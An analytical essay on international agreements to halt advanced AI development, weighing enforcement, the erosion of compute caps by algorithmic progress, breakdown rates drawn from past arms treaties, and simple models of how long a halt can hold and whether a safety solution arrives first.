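Detecting a violation within a few days might be too slow. By then the violator could have finished an intelligence explosion, or copied its new model and methods to a safe place before losing the data centres. A government could also attack the monitoring system by setting millions of expert-level AIs to look for its weaknesses. Davidson proposes that developers everywhere train their AIs to refuse this work. He admits this is tricky, because people strengthening the system also have to look for its weaknesses.

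The destruction could also take too long if a violator had secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips and prepared troops to defend the sites. Davidson would forbid each country to have any military presence near its own data centres. He also sees a problem if a third power catches up. If Europe had some of its data centres near China and some near the United States, neither country could stop a European project alone, and the Americans would have to trust China to destroy the ones near it.

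Davidson worries most about whether a country would be willing to attack a cheat's data centres. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it expects retaliation. The same logic could protect a cheat, since China might leave American data centres alone to avoid losing its own. Striking could also weaken China's position in the race. Davidson points out that each country keeps some chips in storage, where the other can't destroy them, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. By 2040 in the scenario, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States, but if both sides lost everything except their stored chips, it would have only a tenth as much as the United States.

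The invented payoffs from the agreement step can show how convinced of the danger a government would have to be before it destroyed another country's data centres. They were +10 for winning a race, −10 for losing it and −90 for losing control of AI. Suppose the United States cheats and China would have a 30% chance of winning the race that followed. Racing would then be worth −4 to China if nobody lost control, and −90 if somebody did. Suppose also that destroying the data centres would reliably end the danger but have a payoff of −30 for China. It would be the better choice only if China thought the chance of losing control was above about 30%. If the economy came to depend on AI so heavily that the payoff was −60, the chance would have to be above about 65%.

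Stopping a violator could well require destroying most of its physical economy. It could rebuild quickly if its chip factories and robots survived, and Davidson thinks these would make up most of the economy by then. He notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips, when far less money was at stake. A new president also might not share the fears of the one who signed the deal.

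Davidson suggests a possible fix, which is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. This would prevent hesitation, but it would also remove the chance to check whether the alarm was false. If the chance of a serious false alarm were 1% a year, the chance of destroying much of the world economy by mistake within ten years would be about 10%. The proposal would also give AI control of weapons, even though its purpose is to keep people from losing control of AI, and it would conflict with what Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed about military decisions.

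Davidson leans towards a different plan, in which countries freeze computing power first and let capability grow slowly through better methods. A violator would have fewer chips to exploit, and other countries could respond more slowly. Larsen acknowledges that a version of Plan A that mainly limited computing power would be easier to enforce, and wants someone to work it out in detail. But the AI Futures Project replies that concern about secret projects favours its own approach, because methods spread to such projects and computing power doesn't. Davidson accepts that this is a major drawback of his plan and thinks better security could reduce it.

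A freeze on computing power works better than Plan A against a government that openly breaks the agreement using data centres it already has, but worse against a small, undiscovered project. The reply about secret projects doesn't answer Davidson's doubt about willingness to carry out the threat, because a threat that would hurt the one making it so much is believable only if they fear the violation even more.

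### What the odds of enforcement depend on

Since enforcement can succeed without anyone having to stop a violation, its probability is

P(enforcement) = P(nobody tries) + P(someone tries) × P(noticed in time) × P(stopped | noticed in time)

where "tries" means a serious attempt that would succeed if nobody interfered. These invented figures illustrate a confident and a doubtful view:

| | Confident | Doubtful |
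|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a serious attempt | 30% | 60% |
| Others notice in time | 80% | 50% |
| They stop it if they notice | 75% | 30% |
| Enforcement succeeds | 88% | 49% |

Better inspection alone raises the doubtful forecaster's total only slightly, from 49% to 54% if the chance of noticing a project rises from 50% to 80%, because governments still fail to act on most of what they find. Raising the chance of stopping a noticed project to 75% would instead increase the total to about 63%, and halving the chance of an attempt would increase it to about 75%.

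How likely anyone is to attempt a violation depends largely on what the two governments believe. If both are convinced that superintelligence would probably kill their own people, neither has much reason to build it secretly, and each has a strong reason to act against anyone who does. Both were presumably alarmed when they signed, so today's smuggling and weak export controls are a poor guide to how they would behave. But if one of them comes to think it could control superintelligence, it becomes more likely to cheat and less willing to act against others. The second most important factor is when the halt starts. Governments that halt years before anyone could build superintelligence have time for slow inspections and some hesitation, but if they wait until it is a few months away, they would have to catch almost every violation and respond within days.

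## How algorithmic progress wears down a limit on computing power

A limit on computing power can stop working even if nobody breaks it. Because training methods improve, an amount of computing power that is harmless in the first year of a halt might be dangerous in the tenth. An analyst should count this as a failure of duration, because the agreement is still in force but no longer prevents what its members wanted to prevent.

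How long a fixed cap works depends on two numbers. Let G be the compute that a dangerous system would need with today's methods, divided by the cap. Let g be the factor by which better methods reduce that requirement each year. After t years, the system needs G/gᵗ times the cap. The cap fails when this ratio reaches 1, which means that gᵗ = G, so

t = ln(G) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Nobody knows G. A value of 1,000 is only an illustration, and with MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations it would mean that a dangerous system needs 10²⁷ today. The table gives the number of years until a fixed cap fails.

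| Yearly gain (g) | G = 100 | G = 1,000 | G = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 18 | 26 | 35 |
| 3x | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| 6x | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| 16x | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 60x | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

A mistake about g, the yearly rate at which methods improve, usually matters more than a mistake about G, the total improvement needed to defeat the cap. If G is 1,000 and g is 3x, making G ten times larger extends the cap by only about two years, while lowering g to 1.3x extends it by about twenty. With G at 1,000, the cap lasts ten years only if g is less than 2x, and twenty-five years only if g is about 1.3x or less.

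Algorithmic progress also weakens a cap before anyone signs a treaty. If negotiations take five years and methods improve by 3x a year, G falls from 1,000 to about 4, and a cap fixed when negotiations began would last little more than a year after they end. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at their cap could be much more capable by the time an agreement takes effect, and they would let negotiators change the cap.

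### How fast methods have improved

The familiar figure of 3x a year covers 2012 to 2023 and comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used data on about 230 models. The figure covers only pre-training, when a model learns from a very large body of text. It leaves out post-training, when developers refine the model, for example by teaching it to reason at length before it answers.

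Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found a faster rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so the researchers combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. To separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in one family share a training recipe, so comparing them shows how much capability extra compute adds. The researchers credited better methods and data with whatever improvement in the best models extra compute couldn't explain.

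On their scale, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 units of capability, and the best models gained 0.297 units a year beyond what compute explained. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But the 0.168 estimate comes from only twelve models. Using the Llama 3.1 family alone gives a yearly factor of 20, while the two older families give 4 and 5. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50.

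MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a more direct method. For each of several capability levels, it finds the models released between 2023 and 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any before them, and measures how quickly the compute needed fell. The median across levels is 16× a year, and an average weighted toward the better-documented levels is about 60×. The post's best guess, after taking other evidence into account, is 20×, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 200×.

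The results for single levels range from about 2x to 30,000x a year. One reason is that an inefficient model can set the starting point. Grok 3, for example, was the first model to reach one of the levels, and a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with much less compute, a difference too large to come from a week of algorithmic progress. In the online discussion of the post, a critic called the method unreliable and blamed Grok 3 and one other model for the high figures. Without those two, the average fell to 44x but the median stayed at 16x, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the rate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. But for one level over the following year, the critic forecast about a 13-fold fall in the compute required, compared with the post's forecast of a 20-fold fall.

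Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has compared these and other estimates. Its *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of about 10x a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the rate lies between 2x and 50x. If the remaining 20% is split evenly, there is about a 10% chance that the rate is below 2x, as it would need to be for a cap with G at 1,000 to last ten years. However, all of these rates are for a world in which companies are racing to build better AI.

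### Old capabilities and new ones

The MIRI post measures catch-up, meaning how quickly developers learn to reach a capability that somebody has already reached. This is easier than reaching a new one, because later developers know the goal is possible and can use the leading model to train their own, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, using about 3% of the compute. But distillation can't take a model beyond what existing models can do.

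MIRI's agreement would let people keep using models trained with far more compute than the cap allows, and developers could learn from them. Within a few years, models trained within the cap might match the best ones that existed when the halt began. If one of those earlier models was already dangerous, the catch-up rates of 16x to 60x apply and the cap might fail in two or three years. But nobody has built superintelligence, so developers have none to copy. For a halt that starts early enough, the relevant g is the rate at which better methods make new capabilities possible without more compute, and this could be much lower.

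Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the best reason to think the rate of algorithmic progress is lower. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10, or less than 100 when combined with estimates from other research. The 2024 study had implied a 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023.

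They attribute most of the gain to two changes that save more compute the more of it developers use. The first replaced older networks, called LSTMs, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The second better balanced the size of a model with the amount of data it learns from. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grew from 8-fold to 29-fold as they trained more capable models. When they extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the two changes accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

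If this is right, much of the measured progress came from applying more compute to methods developers already had, and a cap that stops training runs from growing would stop those gains too. The other gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for at the 2023 scale come to a factor of only 2.6.

That factor is probably too low as a guide to a halt. The experiments used very small models, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude in compute. The experiments also left out post-training and relied on other people's estimates for data. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, because models kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute.

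The lowest rate in the table, 1.3x, comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he argues that, apart from the transformer and a better balance of model size and data, improvements to the core learning method have raised computing efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He counts data improvements separately.

Byrnes tests his view on nanochat, a small model that matches the performance of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 at one six-hundredth of the cost. He suggests that this saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from fuller use of the chips, 5 from better learning methods and 8 from better data. A cap limits the number of operations, so the first two factors don't weaken it. The other two multiply to 40 over seven years, or about 1.7x a year, and at that rate a cap with G at 1,000 would last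 13 years. Byrnes offers this split only as a plausible one and says he has no experience of training language models.

### How fast methods would improve under a halt

A halt would slow research by limiting experiments, but perhaps not by much. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the experiments in the original papers used. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. About half would also have been possible with 8 H100s, which is half the number that MIRI's draft would let anyone own without monitoring.

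The transformer is one of these innovations. Its inventors trained all the models in their paper on a single machine with eight chips, but most of its benefit appeared only when others used it at much larger scale. A cap might therefore do little to prevent such a discovery while still keeping people from exploiting it fully.

Barnett's figures understate how much compute the research used, because they leave out failed experiments and most of the later, larger tests that showed whether an idea still worked in big models. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of compute, the typical amount rose about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend it would reach 10²⁴ operations by 2028. Gundlach and colleagues add that an idea with large benefits at scale can look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers who could run only small tests might miss it. A commenter on *Algorithmic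 Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most past discoveries would never have happened if the price of compute had not fallen, because researchers found them by trial and error.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that limits on hardware may slow algorithmic progress but can't prevent all of it. It tested several improvements on small models and found that those that help at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. Researchers short of compute would also waste less of it and look harder for methods that suit small models.

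A halt would also take much of the money and many of the people out of research on better methods. Investors would have little reason to pay for methods that nobody could use in a larger model, and talented students would choose other fields. This could make g fall, which the simple formula doesn't allow for. Suppose methods improve 6x in the first year and the logarithm of the yearly gain then shrinks by 20% a year. A cap with G at 1,000 would last 6.6 years instead of 3.9. If the logarithm halved every year instead, methods would improve less than 36-fold in total and the cap would never fail.

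Kokotajlo seems to expect a large slowdown. In his example, a secret project under Plan S improves its methods by one or two orders of magnitude in the ten years to 2040, which is only 1.3x to 1.6x a year.

Automated research could reverse this. Driving people out of the field slows progress less if existing AI systems can do their work, and Scher and Thiergart warn that improving algorithms is intellectual work that AI might automate relatively early. The Epoch AI author doubts that automation would cause an explosion in progress, because he expects a compute shortage to hold it back, but he still gives about a 15% chance to something like a 100,000-fold improvement in one year. At that speed, a cap with G at 1,000 would fail in about seven months.

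### Whether to restrict research as well

People who want a long halt disagree about whether governments should restrict research as well as compute. Byrnes expects language models to give way to a different kind of AI that would need very little compute to reach human-level ability. He thinks the danger comes from researchers who experiment with small models and publish what they find. Once the method is public, tens of thousands of people or groups around the world might be able to use it. A single discovery could then reduce G from 1,000 to below 1, and no cap that allowed ordinary computing would work. For similar reasons, one commenter on Plan A wants governments to punish people for spreading new methods and to ban anyone from founding new AI companies.

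Plan A does almost the reverse, since it makes companies publish their methods. It expects this to reduce the incentive to look for better ones, because a company can't profit much from a discovery that all its competitors can see. The commenter replied that researchers published most of the important advances in machine learning openly, including the transformer, so people evidently make discoveries without expecting to keep them secret. This is a good objection for academic research, but it is weaker for the expensive work that companies do now.

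Another commenter defended Plan A on the grounds that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which is close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues report. But their figure describes past gains and can't rule out a new method that works well on little compute. Byrnes hasn't shown that such a method exists, either. A forecaster has to guess how likely it is that somebody will find and spread one, and the guess matters more for a long halt. If the chance is 2% a year, there is an 82% chance that nobody does so within ten years and a 60% chance that nobody does so within twenty-five.

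Even if Byrnes is wrong, ordinary algorithmic progress of 3x a year would soon make a fixed cap on computing power ineffective, so there is still a case for some limits on research. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks governments would probably need to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months. He would aim the restrictions narrowly at work that makes AI more capable in general. He warns that a government that won't open its military data centres to inspectors may not open its classified research either, but thinks it might struggle to hide the absence of top researchers recruited for a secret programme.

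Barnett's 2025 paper concedes that restrictions would delay AI's benefits as well as its risks, but judges them probably worthwhile. Restrictions could also slow the alignment research that a halt is supposed to make time for. Alignment researchers train models, study how they learn and publish methods, and some of their findings would make AI more capable. Officials would have to decide which papers were safe to release, and they could easily block safe ones or approve dangerous ones. A dataset that a company builds to make its chatbot more pleasant might also make the model more intelligent in ways that standard tests don't measure.

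A ban on publication alone would have a different weakness. Companies and governments could continue the research in private, and outsiders would find it harder to tell how close anyone was to a dangerous system. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with little compute catch up with the leaders, does find that they could catch up much more slowly if the leaders kept their methods secret. But they still catch up in the long run unless shared progress falls to zero. Much of the progress that comes from better data is already private, so a ban on papers would hardly affect it.

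### Lowering the cap over time

Governments could also lower the cap as methods improve. If they divided it by g every year, a dangerous system would always need G times the permitted amount. MIRI's cap would fall from 10²⁴ operations to 10²² in a little over four years at 3x a year, and in less than two at 16x. MIRI's draft leaves training below 10²² operations unrestricted.

Members would have to agree on each reduction, and each would outlaw additional useful training. To avoid repeated negotiations, they could write a schedule into the treaty that lowers the cap automatically unless both governments vote to stop it. The schedule would have to rely on a guess about g, but even a poor guess helps. If the cap falls 3x a year while methods improve 6x, the gap narrows only 2x a year, and a cap with G at 1,000 lasts ten years instead of about four.

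If inspectors lowered the cap only after tests showed that models trained at it had become too capable, a dangerous model might already exist. Barnett argues that nobody could prove to other countries that the model's owner had deleted every copy. The files for the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and a model that needed 10,000 chips or more to train can run on a few. Governments would have to monitor every small group of chips able to run it. So they would need to set the cap well below the level they thought dangerous and keep it there, even though this would prevent some harmless uses of AI.

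A lower cap on training also doesn't stop existing models from becoming more capable when people let them reason for longer. Barnett thinks this may be manageable if dangerous amounts of reasoning need large clusters, since inspectors would already be watching those.

Small clusters are harder to deal with, because the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could reach its cap in about two years. If methods improved so much that a run of that size could train a dangerous system, lowering the legal cap wouldn't physically prevent anyone from training one. To keep a dangerous run from taking less than two years, members would have to reduce the permitted size of an unmonitored group as fast as methods improved. If methods improved 3x a year, the limit would fall from 16 chips to one in two and a half years. At 1.3x a year, that would take between ten and eleven years.

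Someone could also train one model across many permitted groups linked over the internet. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data, though he thinks a competent adversary might evade the providers. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous system, he expects governments could no longer control AI by controlling compute.

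## How long an agreement holds

Members' own actions, as well as algorithmic progress, can end a halt early. A member may withdraw openly or cheat so much that the others stop complying. Support may also fade, so that governments keep the treaty but cut the inspectors' budget and ignore their reports. The duration step succeeds only if none of this happens before people have made superintelligence safe.

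### The breakdown rate

Forecasters can summarise all these dangers in a single breakdown rate, h, the chance per year that an agreement still in force dissolves or stops working. If h stays constant, the chance that the agreement still works after T years is

S(T) = exp(−hT)

At h = 0.05, for example, an agreement has a 61% chance of lasting ten years and a 29% chance of lasting twenty-five.

In July 2026, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, published an estimate that an international slowdown or pause would have a roughly 35–40% chance of declining within five years. He counted a deal as declining if it dissolved or became much less effective, and he thought these two outcomes contributed about equally to the total. He attached wide error bars to the estimate and said his co-authors might disagree.

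His estimate implies an h of about 0.09 to 0.10, because exp(−5h) must equal 0.65 or 0.60. If the rate stayed constant, half of such deals would fail within seven or eight years.

The AI Futures Project seems to expect the rate to fall. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the project's analysis gives a roughly 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. A constant rate fitted to Lifland's five-year figure would give 58–64% over the same ten years. If both numbers describe the same deal, h must drop to between 0.03 and 0.045 in the second five years. The numbers may describe different deals, since the project was still revising its supplements in late September, as Hamamoto (2026) notes in *What Is AI 2040?*.

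Lifland's figure also shouldn't be used for the duration factor without adjustment, because some of the impairment he has in mind is presumably cheating that nobody stops, which the five-step chain already counts under enforcement. If all the impairment were cheating of this kind, only half of his rate would be left for duration. The correction should be no larger than that, because impairment can also come from algorithmic progress or fading support, which belong under duration.

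| Assumption | Still working after 5 years | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland's rate, constant | 60–65% | 36–42% | 8–12% |
| Lifland's rate for five years, then the lower rate that gives 48% failure by year ten | 60–65% | 52% | 27–34% |
| Half of Lifland's rate, constant | 77–81% | 60–65% | 28–34% |

For a ten-year plan, changing these assumptions raises the probability that the agreement lasts from roughly 40% to 65% at most. They matter much more for a long halt. Scher and colleagues expect that their agreement might have to postpone superintelligence for decades. An agreement needs an average h below 0.028, less than a third of Lifland's rate, to have an even chance of lasting twenty-five years.

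### What earlier agreements lasted

No earlier treaty is similar enough to an AI halt for estimating the rate at which halts would break down, but a few show how agreements between rivals end.

| Agreement | In effect | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (battleships) | 1923–1936 | Japan gave two years' notice and left |
| Nuclear test moratorium | 1958–1961 | The Soviet Union resumed testing within days of announcing it |
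| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 to now | North Korea withdrew, and three countries that never joined built weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 to now | The Soviet Union secretly broke it from the start |

The Washington treaty is the most encouraging of the four for advocates of a halt. Five naval powers agreed to stop building new battleships for ten years and scrapped ships already under construction. So great powers can give up the leading weapon of their day in the middle of an arms race. But the competition moved to cruisers, whose numbers had no limit until a second treaty in 1930. Japan then left because its leaders would no longer accept a smaller fleet than Britain's or America's. It left slowly and openly, and battleships take years to build, so the others had time to respond. A country that left an AI halt with its data centres intact might give the others only months.

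The test moratorium is a better guide to what happens if governments freeze AI training while they negotiate. It was a set of parallel promises with no inspectors. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, although it didn't do so, and France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb a few weeks later. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, it carried out more than 50 tests in a little over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. It must have prepared for much of this while the moratorium was still in force. A treaty with inspectors ought to do better, but any pause that leaves countries able to resume training quickly could end in a similar burst of activity.

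The Biological Weapons Convention has been formally in force for over fifty years, but for roughly the first seventeen the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 an anthrax leak from one of the programme's plants killed more than 60 people. The United States accused Moscow of a violation, but the convention had no inspectors to investigate, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. AI chips are much easier to count than cultures of bacteria, so this case is mainly evidence against an unverified halt. It also shows that a breach can last for years after other governments suspect it.

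The Non-Proliferation Treaty has inspectors and has lasted even longer. Its members could have let it lapse after 25 years, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. But the treaty let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons. It is therefore better evidence of how Brazil or South Korea might behave under a halt than of how the United States and China might, because those two would have to stop developing a technology they lead in.

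*Introducing Plan A* treats the START treaties as the clearest precedent. They bound two rivals, with inspections, for most of the period from 1994 until 2023, when Russia suspended its participation over the war in Ukraine. New START expired in 2026. Evidently, a dispute about something else can end an arms treaty that both sides had been keeping. A small violation of a halt could be fatal, whereas neither side had much to fear from a small violation of START because each could still destroy the other.

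The four agreements in the table give a crude estimate of h. Together they cover about 125 years, and two of them ended, so h is 0.016. If the Biological Weapons Convention counts as a failure from its first day, there are three failures in about 73 years, and h is 0.04. Both estimates are well below Lifland's. But the four agreements were picked partly because they are well known, and adding one more short-lived deal like the one with Iran would raise the estimates noticeably. I'd conclude from these precedents only that neither 0.02 nor 0.10 is an absurd rate for a well-inspected treaty.

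### Whether the rate rises or falls with time

Treating h as constant is a simplification. Elections alone give a long agreement repeated chances to fail. Barack Obama's government negotiated the nuclear deal with Iran, and his successor, Donald Trump, withdrew from it. Suppose a halt begins in 2030 and each American presidential election has a 10% chance of producing a president who withdraws. The halt would face two elections in its first ten years and six in its first twenty-five, so it would have an 81% chance of lasting ten years and a 53% chance of lasting twenty-five. These figures don't account for what China might do.

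Success could also weaken the case for continuing. If a halt works, there are no new disasters, and a generation grows up without the fear that voters felt in 2030. Meanwhile, people go without cures and income that AI might have provided. The balance between the two countries will also change. Friedman argues that a government can use monitoring to check whether its rival is complying, but still needs a reason to go on accepting the deal as technology, leaders and relative power change. He would start with narrow obligations, reversible concessions, withdrawal periods and domestic laws that could survive a change of leadership. A withdrawal period gives the other parties time to respond but doesn't prevent a country from leaving, as Japan's two years' notice shows.

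There are also good reasons to expect the rate to fall. Inspectors gain experience, and companies that once lobbied for bigger models move to other products. In the AI Futures Project's Plan S, as Hamamoto describes it, AI research becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists. Such a taboo would make leaving the agreement harder each year, though the AI Futures Project still thinks that even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse within about a decade.

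Lifland guesses that a strict halt is more likely to break down than Plan A, because better AI could help build the technology that keeps a deal stable. He isn't confident, since AI progress could also destabilise the deal. One critic thinks it would, because a ban on all new training is a more obvious place to draw the line than a moving ceiling. Nobody has evidence that settles this. An advocate of a controlled slowdown says that such agreements often broke down in war games, but players who know the game will end soon may take risks that governments wouldn't.

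The overall failure rate will also appear to fall over time, even if no single deal becomes safer, because fragile deals fail first and leave mostly sturdy ones. Suppose half of all possible deals are sturdy, with an h of 0.03, and half are fragile, with an h of 0.19. After five years, 62% still work, which matches Lifland's estimate, and 24% last twenty-five years. A single constant rate that gave the same five-year figure would leave only 9% after twenty-five. Forecasters who are very unsure about h should therefore average the survival chances for different rates rather than put their average rate into the formula, which would give long halts noticeably worse odds.

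### Why growing compute shortens the time to respond

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) makes the most detailed case that an agreement gets harder to sustain. The paper models a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The pause starts when the leader's AI can already automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

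The model starts with the follower's catch-up time, which is how long it would need to draw level if it secretly resumed work while the leader stayed paused. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less and less as the gap shrinks. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time in months is

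T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the ratio of copying to own research at the start. When copying is four times as large as own research, the follower needs about twice as long as its lag suggests. In Gan's full example, where research also speeds up as AI improves, it needs 12 months.

The leader has to discover the breach and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. Its response window is the catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart. Gan sets the restart time at zero in the main example.

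Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1.0 if they race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. If the other does respond in time, they race. A country therefore gains nothing by cheating if the chance of timely discovery is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. If inspectors make discoveries at random at an average rate of m per month, their chance of making one within a window of w months is 1 − exp(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, mw has to be at least 0.383, so halving the window doubles the rate of discovery needed.

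In the example, each country pays 27m for monitoring, where m is the number of discoveries a month. Neither will pay more than 1.5, its gain from a pause compared with a race, so m can be at most 0.056. At that rate, the window must be at least 6.9 months.

The window shrinks because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. Their AI and the visible gap between them stay the same, but a secret project that starts later has more chips. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. It drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. From then on, a pause with enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave each country worse off than no pause.

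| Version of the example | Last month in which both countries could keep cooperating |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

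Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and so more valuable to both sides, without making a breakout more attractive. Unlike the other figures, 31.8 months marks the point where the model stops applying, not a predicted collapse. Gan's pause lasts 36 months, so by then less time remains than the follower would need to catch up, and the scheduled restart would come first.

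Gan repeatedly points out that these dates are illustrations. The values used for survival and control in the model are not based on evidence, and small changes to the risks change the results substantially. The main example uses a 10% risk of catastrophe if both countries pause and 40% if they race. If the racing risk is instead about 80%, as the AI Futures Project's scenario implies, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breach, and the follower would know this.

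The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the main example, a follower that broke out on the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the final level first. If only the finish matters, the follower gains nothing by cheating. Pessimists may object instead that a 32% chance of discovery is far too low. It is high enough that a government weighing the risk against the gain would not cheat, but one that cheats anyway goes undiscovered 68% of the time.

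The direction of the effect holds despite all this, but its size depends heavily on how fast compute grows. Plan A proposes a main pause of five years, over three times as long as the main example allows. But Forethought reports that compute in Plan A's scenario grows only about 1.3-fold to 2-fold a year from 2034 to 2040, while Gan assumes fourfold growth. If everything else in the example stayed the same, compute growing that slowly would take roughly three to nine years to shrink the window as much as Gan's does in 18.9 months. A strict halt that began well before AI could automate its own development would also make the window longer, because a cheat would have further to go. If compute and methods both stood still, the window wouldn't shrink at all.

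### Computing power built up before a collapse

More compute also makes a breakdown more dangerous. In the Plan A scenario, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson calculates that if each tenfold increase in compute brings a fivefold speed-up, a collapse in 2033 would lead to an intelligence explosion 25 times as fast as it would have been without the deal. After a collapse in 2040, it would be about 600 times as fast, so a process that would have taken a year could finish in a day.

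Published but forbidden methods would pile up too, and a country that left the deal could adopt them all at once. More countries and companies could also start an explosion. Each would know that the others could finish within days, which gives it a reason to go first. So the build-up probably raises the breakdown rate as well as the damage a breakdown would do.

How much the risk of collapse counts against a deal depends on how dangerous the world would be without one. Suppose a deal has a 60% chance of collapsing. This figure and the others below are invented.

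| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe with no deal | 90% | 10% |
| Risk if the deal holds | 20% | 3% |
| Risk if it collapses after a large build-up | 99% | 40% |
| Overall risk with the deal | 67% | 25% |

The pessimist should still want the deal, because a race that was already likely to kill everyone can't get much worse. The same deal more than doubles the optimist's risk. If the deal had kept computing power from growing, its collapse would only have returned the world to a 10% risk. The optimist's total risk would then be about 7%, and the deal would be worth having.

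Plan A would also narrow the gap between China and the United States. By Davidson's account, America's share of the world's computing power would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%, and Chinese companies would have access to all the published methods. He worries that China could then win a race if the deal collapsed. An American president with the same worry might leave the deal early, while the lead was still large. Gan's results support this concern, because a follower with more computing power of its own catches up faster, which leaves the countries less time to respond.

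*AI 2040* recognises the problem and relies on each side's ability to destroy the other's data centres. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends growing compute when countries coordinate, provided that they prepare for the deal to break down. More compute also has a safety benefit, because developers could run very large models that reason in readable text, while a plan without new chips might need smaller models whose reasoning people can't follow. Lifland expects that if the deal collapsed after three years, researchers would have got much more useful safety work out of improved AIs than a strict halt would have allowed.

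Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he would start by freezing hardware because that choice is easier to reverse. If governments froze it and later needed more, they could build more, though it would take a while. If they let it grow and then lost confidence in their inspections, they would have to demolish data centres and factories worth a large part of their economies, which they would be very reluctant to do.

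The same argument applies to MIRI's agreement and to Plan S. A ban on training doesn't prevent a build-up if factories keep making chips to run existing models, so a strict halt avoids the problem only if it also limits chip production. Limiting production would lengthen the response window and make a collapse less dangerous. It would also make the halt more expensive for everyone who uses AI and give their governments another reason to leave.

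## Whether the time bought is enough

The last two steps, how long the halt lasts and whether people use the time well enough, depend on each other. Ten years might be enough if a billion reliable AI researchers spend them on alignment, but far too short if only a few hundred people do. What people do with the time can also affect how long the agreement lasts. It therefore makes sense to replace both factors with a single one, the probability that people learn to make superintelligence safe before the agreement breaks down.

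### The race between a solution and a breakdown

Let h be the breakdown rate, as before, and let r be the chance per year that people find a solution if they haven't already. If both rates are constant, the agreement is still working after t years with probability exp(−ht), and the solution arrives in a short interval dt at that point with probability r exp(−rt) dt. Multiplying the two and adding up over all possible times gives

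P(solution first) = ∫₀^∞ r exp(−rt) exp(−ht) dt = r / (r + h)

The average time to a solution is 1/r. If the breakdown rate h is 0.09, about what Lifland's five-year estimate implies, the solution comes before the halt breaks down 69% of the time if it takes 5 years on average, 53% if it takes 10 and 27% if it takes 30. Only the ratio of r to h matters, so doubling the speed of research helps as much as halving the breakdown rate.

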